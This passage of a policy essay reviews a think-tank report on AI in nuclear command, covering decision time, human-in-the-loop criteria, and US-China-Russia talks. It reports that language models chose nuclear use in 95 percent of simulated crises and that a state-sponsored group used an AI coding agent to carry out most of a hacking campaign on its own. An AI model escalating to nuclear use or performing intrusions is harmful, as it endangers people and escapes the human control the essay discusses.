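Leaders' beliefs about the balance also matter, and they can be badly wrong. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentator recalls that before the First World War many people thought railroads and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker. That belief helped speed the march to war, but the new technology actually favored the defender. The commentator sees a similar belief about AI today. It is hard to correct because governments can't measure a rival's military AI as easily as they can count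 missiles and ships. The balance is therefore the hardest of the report's three factors to judge in advance.

### Human decisions and the time to make them

The same commentary challenges the popular fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons by itself. In a King's College London study that made headlines, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The commentator replies that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to AI, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military had published for contractors found none that involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

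The argument about leaders is persuasive, although a secret program wouldn't appear in published requests. But a leader who keeps control of a decision can still make it badly. If AI has shaped the intelligence, the warning and the list of options, the leader may make the final choice only nominally and base it on a machine's error. The commentator accepts part of this, and argues that AI makes war more likely through its effects on people, because it fuels arms races, causes misjudgments and shortens the time to decide.

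The CNAS framework deals well with misjudgment, which depends largely on the role of humans. It is less suited to arms races. They belong under strategic stability, but the three factors rate one use of AI at a time, and two countries can frighten each other into a race even if every system they build is safe.

The three factors don't include time, although it affects all of them. The commentator says countries have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and that hypersonic gliders, which can steer around sensors, cut this to less than ten. This is probably most true for countries that rely on ground radar, since satellites can still detect the launch. With less time, people are more likely to accept the machine's output and less likely to catch an error that two sensors share.

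The time leaders have to decide also depends on their own plans. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers five principles, one of which is to judge AI risks within a country's broader nuclear posture. A government that plans to launch before incoming missiles land has minutes to discover that a confirmed warning is false, while one that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

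## US policy toward China and Russia: the report's recommendations and later events

*Averting AI Armageddon* bases its policy advice on the claim that China's build-up has turned a nuclear order with two leading powers into a more volatile one with three. The summary on the CNAS website describes this change as complete, while the CNAS press release describes the old order as only starting to give way. The press release fits the warhead counts better. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States probably have more than 5,000 each, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China counts as a third power because its arsenal is growing and improving, though it is still much smaller than the other two.

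Three nuclear powers are harder to balance than two. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal arsenals. But if three countries each want as many warheads as the other two combined, they can't all be satisfied, because once one country has that many, the other two fall short. Governments don't have to match their rivals warhead for warhead, since deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. But the United States wants to deter China and Russia at once, and those two have been coordinating more. An American force built to deter both would look larger than necessary to each of them.

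AI might ease this problem or make it worse. Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council staff, discussed one possibility in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. If conventional drones were already circling near a Chinese missile truck, the United States might no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it, or two or three in case the first missed, and could then manage with fewer warheads. But conventional drones would be hunting China's nuclear missiles, the kind of entanglement the CNAS authors warn about.

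### Military AI in the three countries

Outsiders know little about how the three countries use AI in their nuclear forces. Vaddi called each military's use of AI "a well-kept secret". Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public doesn't know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

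The United States has published the most about its general plans. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an "AI-First" strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) criticizes the strategy for treating adoption as a race. The paper summarizes a roundtable held that February with more than 60 specialists, who assumed that AI was already in parts of the nuclear command system. Shanahan had been more doubtful about this.

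Some of the clearest public evidence about China concerns spying. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, and about four break-ins succeeded, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They disclose that Claude largely wrote that part of their paper. The incident shows that Chinese state hackers can use advanced AI, but it provides little evidence about China's missile forces.

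Russia's best-known nuclear automation doesn't depend on modern AI. Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand, was designed to send a launch order even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Russia has also developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and later at the White House, said on ChinaTalk that Washington worries about its accidental use.

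### Knowledge and oversight at home

Two of the report's eight recommendations are that US officials build expertise on AI and nuclear weapons and that they include AI in oversight and reviews of the American arsenal. In practice, someone would have to list every AI tool that feeds into nuclear planning or warning, find out who tested it and for what, and report the results to Congress. That would help with hidden errors, such as a flaw that makes one model misread two sensors.

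Few people have expertise in both AI and nuclear weapons. Vaddi admitted that he can't keep up with McGuire on what AI could do in Vaddi's own field, and thought that most nuclear specialists now working on AI were in the same position. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that policymakers don't know the models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers don't know how nuclear forces work in a crisis.

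The participants also thought that ordinary software testing wouldn't be enough, because a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one. They wanted tests of the people and the software working together. One of the federation's policy options goes further than the CNAS recommendations. It would create "firebreaks", under which a tool approved for maintenance or logistics could not be used in nuclear decisions without a new review. That seems a useful addition, since a one-time review would miss gradual changes in a tool's use.

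### Deciding where people are needed

A third recommendation is to develop criteria for human involvement. The Biden administration had already set a general rule in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire had suggested a similar promise at the White House in 2021 and remembers that Pentagon officials found the idea strange.

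The rule still permits a lot of automation. Lin points out that every step from the satellites to a confident recommendation could be automated, leaving the president nothing else to go on, and there would still technically be a human in the loop. Vaddi raised a similar problem about what happens after the president decides. In the distant future, a president might approve one broad attack plan and leave autonomous weapons to carry out the individual strikes.

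McGuire thinks a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI belongs throughout the rest of the command system. An incident from November 1979 suggests that this restriction is too narrow. Someone loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the report as real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data as a real attack. Only someone who looked beyond the data could recognize the mistake.

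Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. They could serve as a first draft of the criteria the CNAS authors want. Applied to two possible uses, they give very different results:

| Condition that lowers the risk | Predicting when parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes, with aircraft and machinery | Not closely |
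| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Mostly in simulations |
| The system still works without the AI | Yes, on a fixed maintenance schedule | Only if crews keep reading the sensors |
| A safeguard can prevent the worst outcome | Yes, through routine inspections | Partly, if leaders can afford to wait |

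The more of Lin's conditions a use of AI meets, the more sense it makes. Lin doesn't combine the conditions into a score, because they measure different things, so an official would still have to decide how many are enough. The list also leaves out the risk of not using AI, which could matter if a model caught false alarms that people missed.

### Cyber defense, satellites and allies

The fourth recommendation is to invest in AI for cyber and space systems, so that they are harder to disable and less tempting to attack. This is mainly a response to entanglement. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Such an AI would add to nuclear risk without being part of the nuclear command system. Officials could reduce the danger by buying backup satellites and communication links, so that losing one would matter less.

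AI can already help with the cyber part of the recommendation. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old. The Pentagon could use such a model to find weaknesses in its own networks first. But it could also use the model to search Chinese or Russian command networks, and neither country could easily tell which networks it was being used on. The recommendation is therefore safest when the money goes to repairs and backups.

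The fifth recommendation is to consult allies about *extended deterrence*, the American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Vaddi suggests that conventional drones could take over some nuclear tasks. American planners might see this as a way to save money, but an ally might see it as weakening the promise and consider getting nuclear weapons of its own. US officials would therefore have to explain such changes before making them. Britain and France have also promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which gives the allies some common ground. The federation's roundtable report suggests that they next compare definitions and testing methods.

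### Statements and talks with rivals

The report's last three recommendations, all diplomatic, are that Washington bring AI into nuclear talks and nuclear risks into AI talks, promote norms for safe use, and seek ways to manage crises with China and Russia. For example, if an autonomous drone strayed across a border, an official in Washington would need to reach someone in Beijing quickly and convince them that it was an accident, not an attack.

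The best-known norm predates the report. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. US officials had worked toward this for about two years. Vaddi wouldn't call it an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. It was also simpler and narrower than the American promise of 2022. That July, China had broken off talks on reducing nuclear risks because of US arms sales to Taiwan, as Davenport (2026) recounts in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The two countries could apparently agree on this point when they could agree on little else about nuclear weapons.

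Russia does not appear to have made a similar promise. Lin's 2025 list of such commitments includes the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia. Perimeter may be part of the reason, since a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has reason to avoid such a promise. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk and is an adjunct at CNAS, introduced the discussion by claiming that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

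Before Trump's trip to China in 2026, Jacob Stokes, the CNAS report's first author, and Daniel Remler urged him to discuss military AI with Xi. According to the summary in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), they argued that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on new weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May, and their governments then planned the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term.

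In September the two leaders met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These steps closely resemble the CNAS report's recommendations, but there is no public sign that the report led to them. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) doubted that cooperation would deepen much soon, because both countries see AI as a way to compete.

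Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding he described is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear use, but it is also vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Lin's automated chain would seem to comply with it, because a president is at the end of the chain.

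Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The three repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. Russia apparently made no promise about AI in it, since AI is missing from the main points that Croucher (2026) lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

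### The case against limits on AI

Lin doubts that governments can turn statements like these into binding limits. Past nuclear treaties covered things that satellites could see, such as silos, submarines and missile tests. AI work happens indoors, and much of it is civilian. Inspectors in a computer center couldn't tell what a machine was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. A government that accepted limits would also have to give up tools it might want, without knowing whether its rival had done the same. Lin concludes that countries shouldn't rely on mutual limits to protect their nuclear forces from a rival's AI.

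Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, go further and expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while courts and laws hold the United States to it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements as precedents. They also argue that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to computing power. They cite estimates that this advantage could lose half its value in five to ten years, and admit that China already gets chips through smuggling and computing power through cloud services.

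This is a strong argument against a treaty that caps AI capabilities, but the CNAS report doesn't recommend one. A norm is more likely to hold when governments would gain little by secretly breaking it. A country that let a machine make its launch decision would gain little and risk starting a war by mistake, so most governments have their own reasons to keep a promise not to do this. Russia may be an exception if it fears losing its leaders. A country could gain a great deal by secretly using software that finds hidden missiles, so a norm against it would probably fail, as Lin expects. The CNAS approach is therefore better at preventing accidents than at stopping a rival from seeking a first-strike advantage.

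Crisis communications don't require inspections, so they avoid the verification problem, but either side can stop taking part, as China did with the risk-reduction talks in 2024. Export controls don't depend on China's participation, but they can't prevent an American warning system from misinterpreting sensor data. Washington can also pursue both at once. For example, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

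Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable were also skeptical of a grand institution for AI modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation system. The federation's options include small steps such as regular expert meetings, shared reports of AI incidents and common definitions. One panelist defended slowness, arguing that the time diplomats take to talk to each other can help calm a crisis. Participants thought AI companies should rule out the use of their models for nuclear launch authority. Private companies build the leading American models, so they could do this without waiting for China or Russia, though their restrictions would not bind a government that built its own models.
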